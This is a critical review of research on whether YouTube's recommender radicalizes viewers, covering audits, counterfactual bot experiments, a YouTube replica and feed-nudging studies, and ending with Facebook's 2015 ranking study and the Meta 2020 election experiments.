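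Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev judged YouTube more favourably in *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019). They classified political channels, traced the recommendations between them and concluded that the algorithm favoured mainstream news and steered viewers away from extremist channels. But they too collected the recommendations without logging in. YouTube's 2016 candidate generator relied heavily on a user's recent watches and searches, and a logged-out browser has none. Both audits therefore tested what YouTube recommends to a new viewer, whereas Tufekci's argument was about recommendations that have begun to adapt to a viewer's tastes.

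*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes an audit of the same kind in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. Browsers without cookies opened YouTube's "National News" section, picked a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. At each step they recorded up to 20 recommendations, which the researchers labelled by source and political leaning. Autoplay models a passive viewer well, but this simulated viewer, too, had no viewing history.

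### Trained accounts and volunteers

In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues argue that audits using accounts with no history probably understate the problem, because such accounts never set off the feedback loop between viewing and recommendations. Two earlier audits of this kind found that about 5 and 16 per cent of the paths they followed led from moderate to extreme channels. In the second audit, paths to the left made up 11 of the 16 percentage points.

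Haroon's team trained automated accounts by having them watch videos with a particular political slant. YouTube then recommended videos that matched that slant, and the recommendations became increasingly radical, especially for right-leaning accounts. This supports the prediction that recommendations grow more extreme the further a viewer follows them. It is weaker evidence about real viewers, because Stray and colleagues warned that tests using accounts with such uniform viewing habits can overstate what people are shown.

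*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022) used the accounts and viewing histories of real YouTube users. Volunteers logged in, started from an assigned video and followed recommendations by a fixed rule, so their tastes affected what YouTube offered but not what they clicked. The recommendations drifted towards a narrower range of political views, which the team described as a very mild echo chamber, and on average moved slightly to the right. The vast majority of volunteers did not end up in a series of ever more extreme videos.

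YouTube may also learn about people from what they do elsewhere on the web. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a test in which fresh browsers, not logged in to Google, load articles from extreme-left, left, right, extreme-right or misinformation sites and then open YouTube's home page. A control group opens the home page without loading any articles. A difference between the groups' home pages would mean that political reading on other sites can affect what YouTube shows even logged-out visitors.

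### What people watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied what people watched rather than what YouTube recommended. They analysed the browsing histories of a representative sample of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. News accounted for 11 per cent of YouTube viewing, and most of that news came from mainstream outlets. Within a single session, people did not move towards more extreme videos on either the left or the right. Those who watched far-right videos also consumed a fair amount of far-right material on other sites. The team found little evidence that YouTube drives people to radical content.

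The flat sessions are good evidence against radicalization in a single evening, but a change over months could leave each session flat. The histories also omit the recommendations that YouTube showed. According to other researchers' summary of the same work, 36 to 41 per cent of views of alternative and extreme videos came from outside YouTube, and 36 to 39 per cent came from another YouTube video. Many of the moves between videos were presumably recommendations, so the recommender could account for about a third of this viewing.

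Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the videos people watched and the recommendations shown beside them. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans from a YouGov survey panel let a browser extension track them for a median of 133 days. The team used experts' lists of 322 "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Steven Crowder, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Nearly all of these channels are on the right.

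Only 15 per cent of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched any from an extremist one. After weighting, 1.7 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist ones. Those shares correspond to about 20 and 7 people in this sample.

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative videos, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of extremist videos. About half the views of each kind followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as another social network.

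Viewing was also linked to attitudes that many participants had expressed two years earlier, in a 2018 survey. Its questions measured hostile sexism by asking, for example, whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The team's model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The upper figure is uncertain because there were so few heavy viewers, but viewing clearly rose with hostile sexism. Racial resentment also predicted viewing when the team tested it alone, but not after they accounted for sexism.

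Chen and colleagues looked for "rabbit holes" by applying four conditions one after another. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
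| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The team concluded that rabbit holes were rare in late 2020. However, the share of visits falls by a factor of 17 from the top of the table to the bottom, because subscribers do most of the clicking, while the share of participants falls by only a little more than half. About 3 in 100 participants took at least one such step in a few months, which would be 300,000 people in an audience of ten million. For extremist videos alone, the share was 1 in 100. But one step is far from radicalization, and the team found no tendency for longer sessions to contain more alternative or extremist videos.

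People who subscribed to an alternative channel made 67 per cent of the clicks on recommendations to alternative videos, but subscribers to extremist channels made only 49 per cent of the clicks on recommendations to extremist videos. The rest came from people who subscribed to no extremist channel, though some of them may have subscribed to alternative ones.

Phone viewing is probably the largest gap in the data. The extension recorded only browser activity, and Google reported in January 2018 that 60 per cent of YouTube viewing was on mobile devices. Chen and colleagues describe their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound.

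### Supply and demand

The most striking evidence that audiences moved towards the extreme comes from comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected 72 million comments by about six million people, and followed users who had not yet commented on alt-right videos. Among people who in 2017 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos, about 12 per cent commented on an alt-right video the following year, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had commented only on mainstream media channels. About 40 per cent of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

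The 12 per cent figure represents a little over 60,000 people, but that is 5 per cent of the 2017 group's 1.25 million members. The percentages seem to cover only users whom the team could still track a year later, and people who keep commenting may be the most committed. The analysis also followed movement in only one direction, so it can't show how many people left the alt-right over the same period.

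Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, accept that commenters moved but doubt that the algorithm converted them. They argue that people with far-right sympathies already existed, and that television and newspapers offered them little that matched their views. YouTube made such content easier to supply, because one person with a webcam can produce an hour of political video in an hour and fans can pay creators directly through livestream donations and monthly subscriptions. On the demand side, they point to job losses, social isolation and distrust of institutions, which had left many people, especially young men, with grievances and free time. In their account, the recommender matters because it efficiently matches viewers with videos that suit tastes they already have.

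Munger and Phillips examined view counts for 35 right-wing channels. Viewing of the alt-lite and alt-right rose until mid-2017, then fell steeply, about 18 months before YouTube's 2019 change to its recommendations. Uploads kept rising, while viewing of mainstream conservative channels grew or held steady. If the recommender were steadily pushing people to the extreme, the far right's audience should have kept growing. Munger and Phillips suggest that some viewers had watched the far right only because nothing closer to their own views was available, and left when conservatives such as Ben Shapiro arrived.

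In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied to an early version of the argument. He pointed out that YouTube had banned several of the most popular alt-right channels, including those ranked first, third and fifth by views in his own data. If those channels were missing, the fall could partly reflect the bans. He also argued that existing demand doesn't explain why people moved from milder to more extreme videos over several years, which suggested to him that the platform was drawing new people in. He conceded that his own study had not shown that the algorithm mattered, but warned against treating this as proof that the algorithm didn't matter, because the study covered a few months of 2019 and did not include personalization.

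The view counts also don't show when people watched. YouTube's public data give only each video's total views, so the monthly figures appear to group views by upload date. Newer videos had less time to gather views, which makes the date of the peak uncertain but cannot explain why conservative videos did better than others of the same age. When Munger and Phillips collected the counts again in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier trends were hard to make out.

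Migration is also a poor test of the two accounts, because both predict it. Suppose a man comments on podcast interviews in 2016, on alt-lite videos in 2017 and on alt-right videos in 2018. He may have held far-right views throughout and moved to videos that matched them more closely as more of these appeared, or the videos may have changed his mind. His comments would be the same in either case. Munger and Phillips call their explanation a hypothesis that fits the trends, and acknowledge that earlier changes to the recommender may have cut the far right's audience.

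Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) develops the framework around audience measurement. Creators can see each video's views and likes and use them to decide what to make next, much as the simulated creators in Lucherini and colleagues' study made more of whatever users picked. This could make the supply of videos on YouTube more extreme even if each viewer's recommendations were harmless.

### Opinions measured a year apart

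*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) examined whether creators lead audiences or follow them, measuring both opinions and viewing. The researchers surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. Participants rated how willing they were to support groups that break the law or use violence for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. The researchers classed the 158 people whose scores rose most as having become more extreme. They had enough viewing records for 52 of these people, whom they compared with 286 people whose scores had changed little.

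The more extreme group watched videos whose titles and transcripts contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance than those the comparison group watched. Between the first and last quarters of the year, the more extreme group's exposure to anger fell by 31 per cent, while the comparison group's rose by 11 per cent. The gap should have widened if increasingly angry videos had radicalized the more extreme group. The difference seems to have been largest before most of the change in opinion could have happened, which is at least as consistent with viewers already preferring angry videos as with the videos persuading them.

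Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether the language of newly published videos helped predict the language of what people watched over the following days, or the reverse. For the more extreme group, language about power and opposing groups changed first in new videos and then in what people watched, while angry language in each predicted angry language in the other. They interpreted the anger result as a loop in which angry videos attract viewers, who attract more angry videos. This method shows which series moves first, not which causes the other, and both could be responding to events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They also ran 24 such tests and reported the best time lag for each, so one or more of the six significant results could easily be chance.

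The classification of people is also fragile. Each participant answered questions on two issues, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more. Taking the larger of two changes produces an average rise even if opinions are as likely to soften as to harden, so part of the "shift towards extremism" may be noise. The study usefully tries to link viewing with opinions, but with 52 people in the main group, it provides only limited evidence.

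### Why the cause remains uncertain

Suppose that one in every 1,000 recommendations beside mainstream videos points to an extremist channel, and that viewers click on one in 100 of those. An audit with automated accounts would measure the first rate, while viewing records would show one click for every 100,000 recommendations. Neither figure measures how many of those viewers would have reached the channel anyway, through a search or a friend's link. Experiments with bots that copy a real user's history try to estimate this.

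Subscriptions don't show whether YouTube's recommendations created a viewer's interest in a channel. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign that the viewer wanted the videos, which is reasonable for predicting what she will watch next. But someone who subscribed in 2017 because YouTube kept recommending a channel would look the same in 2020 as someone who had searched for it. The attitudes recorded in 2018 don't settle this either, because far-right channels had been growing on YouTube for several years by then and recommendations may already have influenced viewers. Jiang and colleagues model a process in which showing people what they like makes them like it more. In that model, a viewer whose interest had already grown strong would look the same as one who had always had it.

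The timing of the studies adds to the uncertainty, because YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019 and nearly all the systematic records of its political recommendations come from after that date. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected theirs in mid-2019, and Chen and colleagues in 2020. Outsiders cannot retrieve old recommendations, so nobody can repeat Tufekci's test on the system she used. The earlier evidence consists of informal tests, press investigations, and records of comments and views that do not include the recommendations people saw.

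YouTube has claimed that its changes halved the watch time that recommendations brought to borderline videos and harmful misinformation. Chen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has checked this against data on what people watched. If the claim is right, the low rates that researchers measured in 2020 are a poor guide to what viewers saw in 2016 or 2017.

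## YouTube and radicalization: experiments that separate the algorithm from the viewer

To find out how the same person's viewing and opinions would change with different recommendations, researchers have used bots that copy real viewers, built a replica of YouTube, and changed the data YouTube receives about its users.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans that the ratings company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The team took the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos and divided their viewing into 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive videos each. Far-right news dominated only 1.1 per cent of these histories, so a random sample would have contained almost none.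 The team therefore chose 93 far-right and 32 centrist histories, which they called focal users. They classified each history by its first 60 videos only, so a person who lost interest in the far right after that could still be in the sample.

For each focal user, four bots logged in to Google accounts and watched the user's first 60 videos in order, spending about half as long on each video as the real person had. YouTube then had the same viewing record for all four. Over the next 60 videos they diverged:

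- The control bot kept replaying the user's own history.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked any of the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked any of the top 15 videos on the home page.

YouTube gives identical accounts somewhat different recommendations, so the team repeated the experiment an average of 2.61 times per focal user. That produced 1,304 trajectories, each 120 videos long.

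Each video received the partisan score of its channel. The scores average zero, with positive numbers on the right, and have a standard deviation of 0.08. Anything above 0.16 counts as far-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as

preference = control bot's score − rule-following bot's score.

If the video in a user's own history scores 0.20 at some step and the "up next" bot's video scores 0.12, her preference at that step is the gap between them, 0.08. The table gives the team's estimates of preference under each rule, and how much the gap widens for each far-right video among the first 60.

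| Rule | Estimated preference | Confidence interval | Increase per far-right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.002 |

All three estimates are positive, so the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that leaned less to the right than those the real users went on to watch. The gaps range from a fifth to three fifths of a standard deviation. Each estimate is the constant term of a regression that also includes the mix of videos in the first 60. The constant equals the average gap only if the researchers subtracted the average from each of those other variables, so the sign and rough size of the estimates are more informative than their exact values.

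For centrist users, the four bots watched similar material. The difference was large for heavy viewers of far-right videos. Having 20 more far-right videos among the first 60 widened the "up next" gap by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The team found the same pattern in a separate experiment on far-left viewers. It also held when the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribed to those users' three most visited channels.

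The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as evidence that viewing does not become more extreme as users watch more videos, although the gap would also stay constant if the user and the bot drifted in the same direction. They also found that watching several far-right videos in quick succession predicts more far-right viewing afterwards, possibly because the recommender overreacts to such bursts. But the gap between the user and the rule-following bots generally widened after a burst, which suggests that the recommender was not overreacting.

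### What the gap measures

In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, an article from the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, Hosseinmardi says that the gap corresponds to users' "intrinsic preference" for partisan content. That interpretation holds only if the control bot represents what a person would watch based on her tastes alone. But the real user saw YouTube's recommendations and clicked on some of them, so her later history reflects both her tastes and the recommender.

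Suppose one in ten videos on a woman's home page is far-right, but such videos make up half of what she watches. A bot that picks at random from the same page would watch 10 per cent far-right videos. In the experiment, the difference of 40 percentage points would be attributed to her preference, and the recommender would appear to moderate her viewing. But if she would have watched only 5 per cent far-right videos using just searches and friends' links, the recommender raised her far-right viewing tenfold.

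The experiment therefore compares a person who chooses among recommendations with a program that follows them automatically. It is good evidence against the claim that YouTube leads passive viewers to more extreme videos than partisans choose on their own. It can't show how much less far-right material those partisans would watch without a recommender.

Recommendations may also have shaped the users' tastes before the experiment started, as with the subscribers in Chen and colleagues' study. The bots have no tastes that videos could change, so the experiment measures only exposure and simulated viewing. The Annenberg headline overstates what the experiment can show, because radicalization is a change in what people believe.

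The scores are also coarse, because every video from a channel has the same one, so the method cannot detect when a viewer moves from a channel's milder videos to its harsher ones. The main analysis left out the roughly 20 per cent of videos that had no score, but the team got similar results after estimating the missing scores.

The bots also differed from people in ways that limit the results. In early 2023, they squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they copied only desktop viewing. They did not copy people's reading on other websites, which may affect YouTube's recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* studies this possibility. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their results apply only to YouTube after its changes in 2019.

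### How quickly recommendations change

The same team measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Their bots copied the viewing histories of 44 users from the medium and heavy far-right groups. Some bots watched 30 of a user's videos and others watched 120, and then all of them switched to the history of a randomly chosen centrist.

Within about 30 videos, a period the researchers call the recommender's "forgetting time", the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get, and the length of the far-right history made no difference. The home page also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos kept appearing there for at least 90 videos after the switch. It adjusted more slowly for bots with the longer history.

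The difference probably arises because the sidebar depends heavily on the video that is playing, while the home page has to rely more on the account's history. If so, a fast-changing sidebar is weak evidence about how much of a person's history YouTube retains. The bots also stopped watching far-right videos completely and never clicked on the ones still recommended, much like someone who has firmly decided to leave. A viewer who is still half interested might click on those videos and so be recommended more of them.

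### A replica of YouTube

To find out whether recommendations change opinions, researchers need to control what real people see. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States.

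In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and returned a week later to use the site. They watched an opening video, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. They could skip a video after 30 seconds, and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. They then answered the questions again.

The recommendations came from YouTube's own network, but the researchers altered the mix. In the "slanted" version, three of the four videos took the same side as the video the participant had just watched, and one took the other side. In the "balanced" version, the split was two and two. The researchers grouped participants as liberals, moderates or conservatives by their earlier answers. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates got a liberal or a conservative one at random.

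The slanted version was less of a bubble than it sounds, because its recommendations followed the viewer's latest choice. A viewer who started with a liberal video and picked at random would choose a liberal video next 75 per cent of the time. If she picked a conservative one, the next four recommendations would lean conservative. Because of these switches, her overall chance of picking a liberal video would fall to 63 per cent on the second choice, 56 per cent on the third and 53 per cent on the fourth. The average is 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the balanced version, a difference of about half a video over four choices. A recommender that kept track of which side a viewer was on, as YouTube's home page partly seems to, would not switch so easily.

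### Viewing changed more than opinions

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. On average across the three experiments, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Every group of liberals and conservatives also preferred like-minded videos, choosing them 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random.

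The slant sometimes had a large effect on how long moderates stayed. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a liberal video in one minimum-wage experiment stayed 7.3 minutes longer, while those who started with a conservative video in the gun-control experiment left 4.9 minutes sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their sample leaned somewhat liberal and disliked being offered one conservative video after another. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory that took part, reports limited effects on both viewing and opinions, but this understates the paper's findings on viewing.

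The researchers measured opinions by averaging the answers to five or eight questions into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For most groups, slanted and balanced recommendations produced no detectable difference in this index, trust in the media or affective polarization. Both exceptions came from the minimum-wage experiment that recruited participants through YouGov. Slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further to the right than balanced ones did, and left moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. Another minimum-wage experiment, with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, found neither effect.

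The experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index, depending on the experiment. A difference of 0.04 would result if 16 per cent of people moved one step towards the conservative end on every five-point question. The questions were sensitive enough to pick up some persuasion, because moderates who saw slanted recommendations gave slightly more conservative answers if their opening video was conservative rather than liberal. With balanced recommendations, the opening video made no discernible difference. The first video may therefore matter more when the recommendations share its slant, although the paper does not report a direct test of that interaction.

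The fourth experiment, in 2024, tested whether a rabbit hole changes opinions. Participants could not choose what to watch and saw a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalating series had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant one, though moderates' opinions depended on whether the whole series was liberal or conservative. The researchers had to build the escalating series themselves, because the real recommendations they collected for extreme videos were, on average, slightly more moderate than the videos themselves.

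### What the replica could not test

If one participant in 100 had moved halfway across the index and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by 0.005, well below what the experiments could detect. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible group. The data on opinions also come from fewer people than the headline number of participants suggests. The first three experiments recruited 7,851 people and analysed 6,044, after excluding those who took part more than once or did not engage with the site.

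People's views on these topics may have been hard to change. Many Americans already have firm views on gun control, though the researchers chose the minimum wage because it divides people less along party lines. They ruled out subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism on ethical grounds, but Tufekci's argument was partly about such subjects. The recommendations also were not based on participants' viewing histories, so the experiment tested a slanted feed rather than a personalized one.

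Some participants may not have noticed the videos' slant, and people choosing from a feed can only seek out or avoid a viewpoint they recognise. In a separate test, people correctly guessed a video's political leaning from its thumbnail, channel name and view count more often than chance, but they found liberal videos about gun control especially hard to identify.

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) list funding from the National Science Foundation, two centres at Harvard, a Princeton grant and an unrestricted grant from Meta for research on misinformation and polarization in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, the preprint of the first three experiments. Meta competes with YouTube, but it also runs its own recommenders, so it benefits from findings that recommenders do little harm. The team registered its analysis plans in advance and published its data and code,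 so others can check whether the results follow from the data.

### Changing what YouTube learns

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on the real site between November 2022 and January 2023. YouGov recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week and asked them to install a browser extension for four weeks. In the first week, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what participants watched.

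In the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos every ten minutes for one group in a background tab that the user did not see, so that YouTube would add them to the user's history. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet, and all the outlets had high reliability ratings. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. The control group's YouTube was unchanged. The table shows news as a share of recommendations and of viewing.

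| Group in Yu and colleagues | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background news videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The background videos doubled the share of news in people's recommendations and quadrupled its share of their viewing. After adjustment for differences between the groups, people in this group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. The banner had no detectable effect. Only about one person in eight clicked its button, and participants already agreed strongly that following the news was important, so they had little need for a reminder.

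This is clear evidence that changing YouTube's data about a person can change what they watch, even when their stated views about news stay the same. But people did not watch more political videos from non-news channels, such as those by vloggers, and they did not watch more or fewer videos from radical and conspiratorial channels.

The balanced mix also moved recommendations towards the political centre. On the team's scale of political slant, where zero is neutral, the average recommendation to very conservative users fell from 0.35 before the intervention to 0.24 in the week after it. Users chose videos that leaned further than their recommendations did. Before the intervention, the videos that very conservative users watched averaged 0.59. This agrees with the finding that bots following recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they copied.

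### The strength of the loop

After the extension stopped playing news, news still made up 19 per cent of recommendations in the fourth week, but its share of viewing fell from 18.7 to 8.7 per cent, about twice the original level. The researchers suggest that people watched less news because the week fell over Christmas or New Year for most of them. Whatever the reason, recommendations alone did not determine how much news people watched.

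Yu and colleagues also estimated how recommendations and viewing influenced each other from day to day. A 1-percentage-point increase in the share of news recommended predicted a 0.16-point increase in the share watched, while a 1-point increase in the share watched predicted a 0.02-point increase in the share recommended. They conclude that the two reinforce each other, and that recommendations influence viewing more than viewing influences recommendations.

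The reinforcement looks weak, though. Multiplying the two numbers shows that one extra point of recommended news leads, through the loop, to only about 0.003 points more. For the loop to build on itself, that figure would need to be closer to 1. These are daily averages for news, which most participants rarely watched, so they may miss a stronger loop within a single session or on a subject that a viewer loves. The estimate also leaves out the effect of YouTube's longer-term record of a viewer. News recommendations persisted in the fourth week, which suggests that this effect is considerable.

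### From weeks to months

At the end of the third week, Yu and colleagues surveyed participants about political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs, polarization and support for democratic norms. They found no effect of watching more news on any of these. This test was weaker than the one for viewing because it related people's answers to how many news videos they had watched instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. The researchers adjusted for earlier answers where they had them, but people who watch a lot of news may differ in other ways. The analysis covered only the 1,188 participants who used YouTube enough, and the intervention lasted two weeks.

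Nobody has run the replica experiment long enough to see whether small effects add up. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers behind the replica, says in *Research Record*, a Princeton article by Pavlak (2025), that "We can rule out modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term". He adds that longer-term estimates might require assumptions about how fast persuasion fades. Those assumptions greatly affect the estimates. Suppose each session moves a viewer by 0.01 on the index, too little for the experiments to detect. If a tenth of the accumulated change lasts until the next session, the total never exceeds about 0.011. If nine tenths lasts, the total approaches 0.1.

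A five-month experiment suggests that repeated exposure can measurably change opinions, although it tested the accounts people follow and not the recommender. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 from August 2024 to January 2025. They asked some to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and others to follow five non-political creators. Some participants could earn $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

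Around the election, participants with the quiz incentive who followed progressive creators held more liberal policy positions than those who followed non-political ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Part of this difference arose because the group following non-political creators had moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because its members, who were mostly liberal, spent more time on social media while conservative content was doing well there. By January the difference in policy attitudes had shrunk, but those who followed progressive creators still gave more to liberal causes.

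Following the creators did not significantly change the political mix of the other content participants saw, so the experiment shows the effect of the chosen accounts, with no sign that the platforms' algorithms amplified it. A recommender could still have similar effects by leading people to follow new accounts, a possibility that experiments on X's feed have examined.

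## Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election: the experiments published in 2023

Researchers studying YouTube had to build a copy of the site or run accounts that imitated real viewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics change the real feeds of consenting users for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. The team published its first four papers in July 2023. Three describe experiments that greatly changed what people saw but had little or no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Researchers still disagree about how much these results rule out.

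### Facebook's own measurement in 2015

Facebook's data scientists had already tried to measure how much its ranking filtered out opposing views. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) analysed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles. The study scored 226,000 "hard" news stories, on subjects such as politics and world affairs, by the average politics of the users who shared them. A story was "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, and for a conservative if mostly liberals did.

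The researchers then compared the share of cross-cutting stories at each stage between posting and reading. A random selection of the hard news on Facebook would have been about 45 per cent cross-cutting for liberals and 40 per cent for conservatives. Among stories that people's friends shared, the figures were 24 and 35 per cent. Ranking made cross-cutting stories 8 per cent less likely to appear than like-minded ones for liberals, and 5 per cent less likely for conservatives. After adjustment for a story's position in the feed, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17 per cent less likely.

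Applied in turn, these figures imply that a liberal whose friends shared 24 per cent cross-cutting news would see between 22 and 23 per cent in her feed, and that such stories would make up between 21 and 22 per cent of her clicks. For a conservative, the share would fall from 35 per cent of what friends shared to 34 per cent of the feed and 30 per cent of clicks. The choice of friends mattered far more than ranking or clicking for liberals, but only slightly more than clicking for conservatives.

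Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. That is true of the conservatives in their data, but ranking had a slightly larger effect than individual choices on liberals, an objection that Fortune (2015) reported from the sociologist Nathan Jurgenson. A summary that Science printed with the article gives figures of 15 per cent for ranking and 70 per cent for clicks, much larger than the article's own estimates.

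Critics objected most to the sample. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently*, found in the supplementary material that only 9 per cent of adult American users listed a political affiliation, and that Facebook's researchers could place only 46 per cent of those on a scale from liberal to conservative. That leaves about 4 per cent of users, before excluding people who logged in on fewer than four days a week. She doubted that such people could represent Facebook users in general, since they probably relate to politics differently. In the early online version of the study, the researchers claimed to "conclusively establish" their result for Facebook, but in the printed version they limited the claim to "the population under study here".

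In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook researchers put the share at 25 per cent of active American adults, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 4 per cent of users. If the 10.1 million people in the sample were 4 per cent of users, Facebook had about 250 million adult users in the United States, roughly the whole adult population, while 25 per cent implies only about 40 million active ones. Either way, the sample was a self-selected minority. Its members logged in more often than other users, and men were more likely than women to qualify. The researchers also reported that people with weaker political affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage, which suggests that ordinary users saw a more mixed selection than the sample did.

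Ranking and choice are also harder to separate than the comparison implies. According to *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (Social Media Collective, 2015), a critique by Christian Sandvig, the same link was 10 to 15 per cent more likely to get a click at the top of the feed than in fortieth place. Facebook suggests friends to its users, so its algorithms helped create the friend networks that the Facebook study treats as the users' own. The study measured exposure and clicks without asking users what they believed.

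### How academics and Meta divided the work in 2020

Solomon Messing, one of the 2015 researchers, and Annie Franco, a colleague at Facebook, later pushed for a different kind of study. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing explains that an earlier project had given outsiders direct access to Facebook data but had produced little research, partly because its privacy protections did not suit such complex work. He wanted outside academics and company researchers to work together and to preregister their analyses, filing their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. This would make it harder to report only the convenient results. Messing left Facebook in January 2020 and has had little involvement since.

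Meta recruited participants with invitations at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. Those who agreed shared their activity on the platform and could take five surveys, two before the experiments and three during them. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers also invited participants to let software track their internet use elsewhere. Because people who accept an invitation to take part may differ from those who ignore it, the researchers weighted the survey answers to make the samples resemble the eligible users.

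The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication. Meta covered the research costs, but the lead academics took no payment from it. However, Meta held the raw data, and its employees worked with the academics on the analysis code. Other researchers can now apply to a university data archive for a version of the data with identifying details removed.

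The project also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission*, which Science published alongside the 2023 papers, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that other companies and universities should not copy the arrangement. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed them to be, and Meta's staff knew far more than they did about the data and the systems that produced them. Outsiders cannot ask to analyse a dataset they do not know exists. Preregistration does not solve this problem, because it covers only the questions researchers think to ask.

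### A chronological feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random part of their sample from late September to late December 2020. The samples included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

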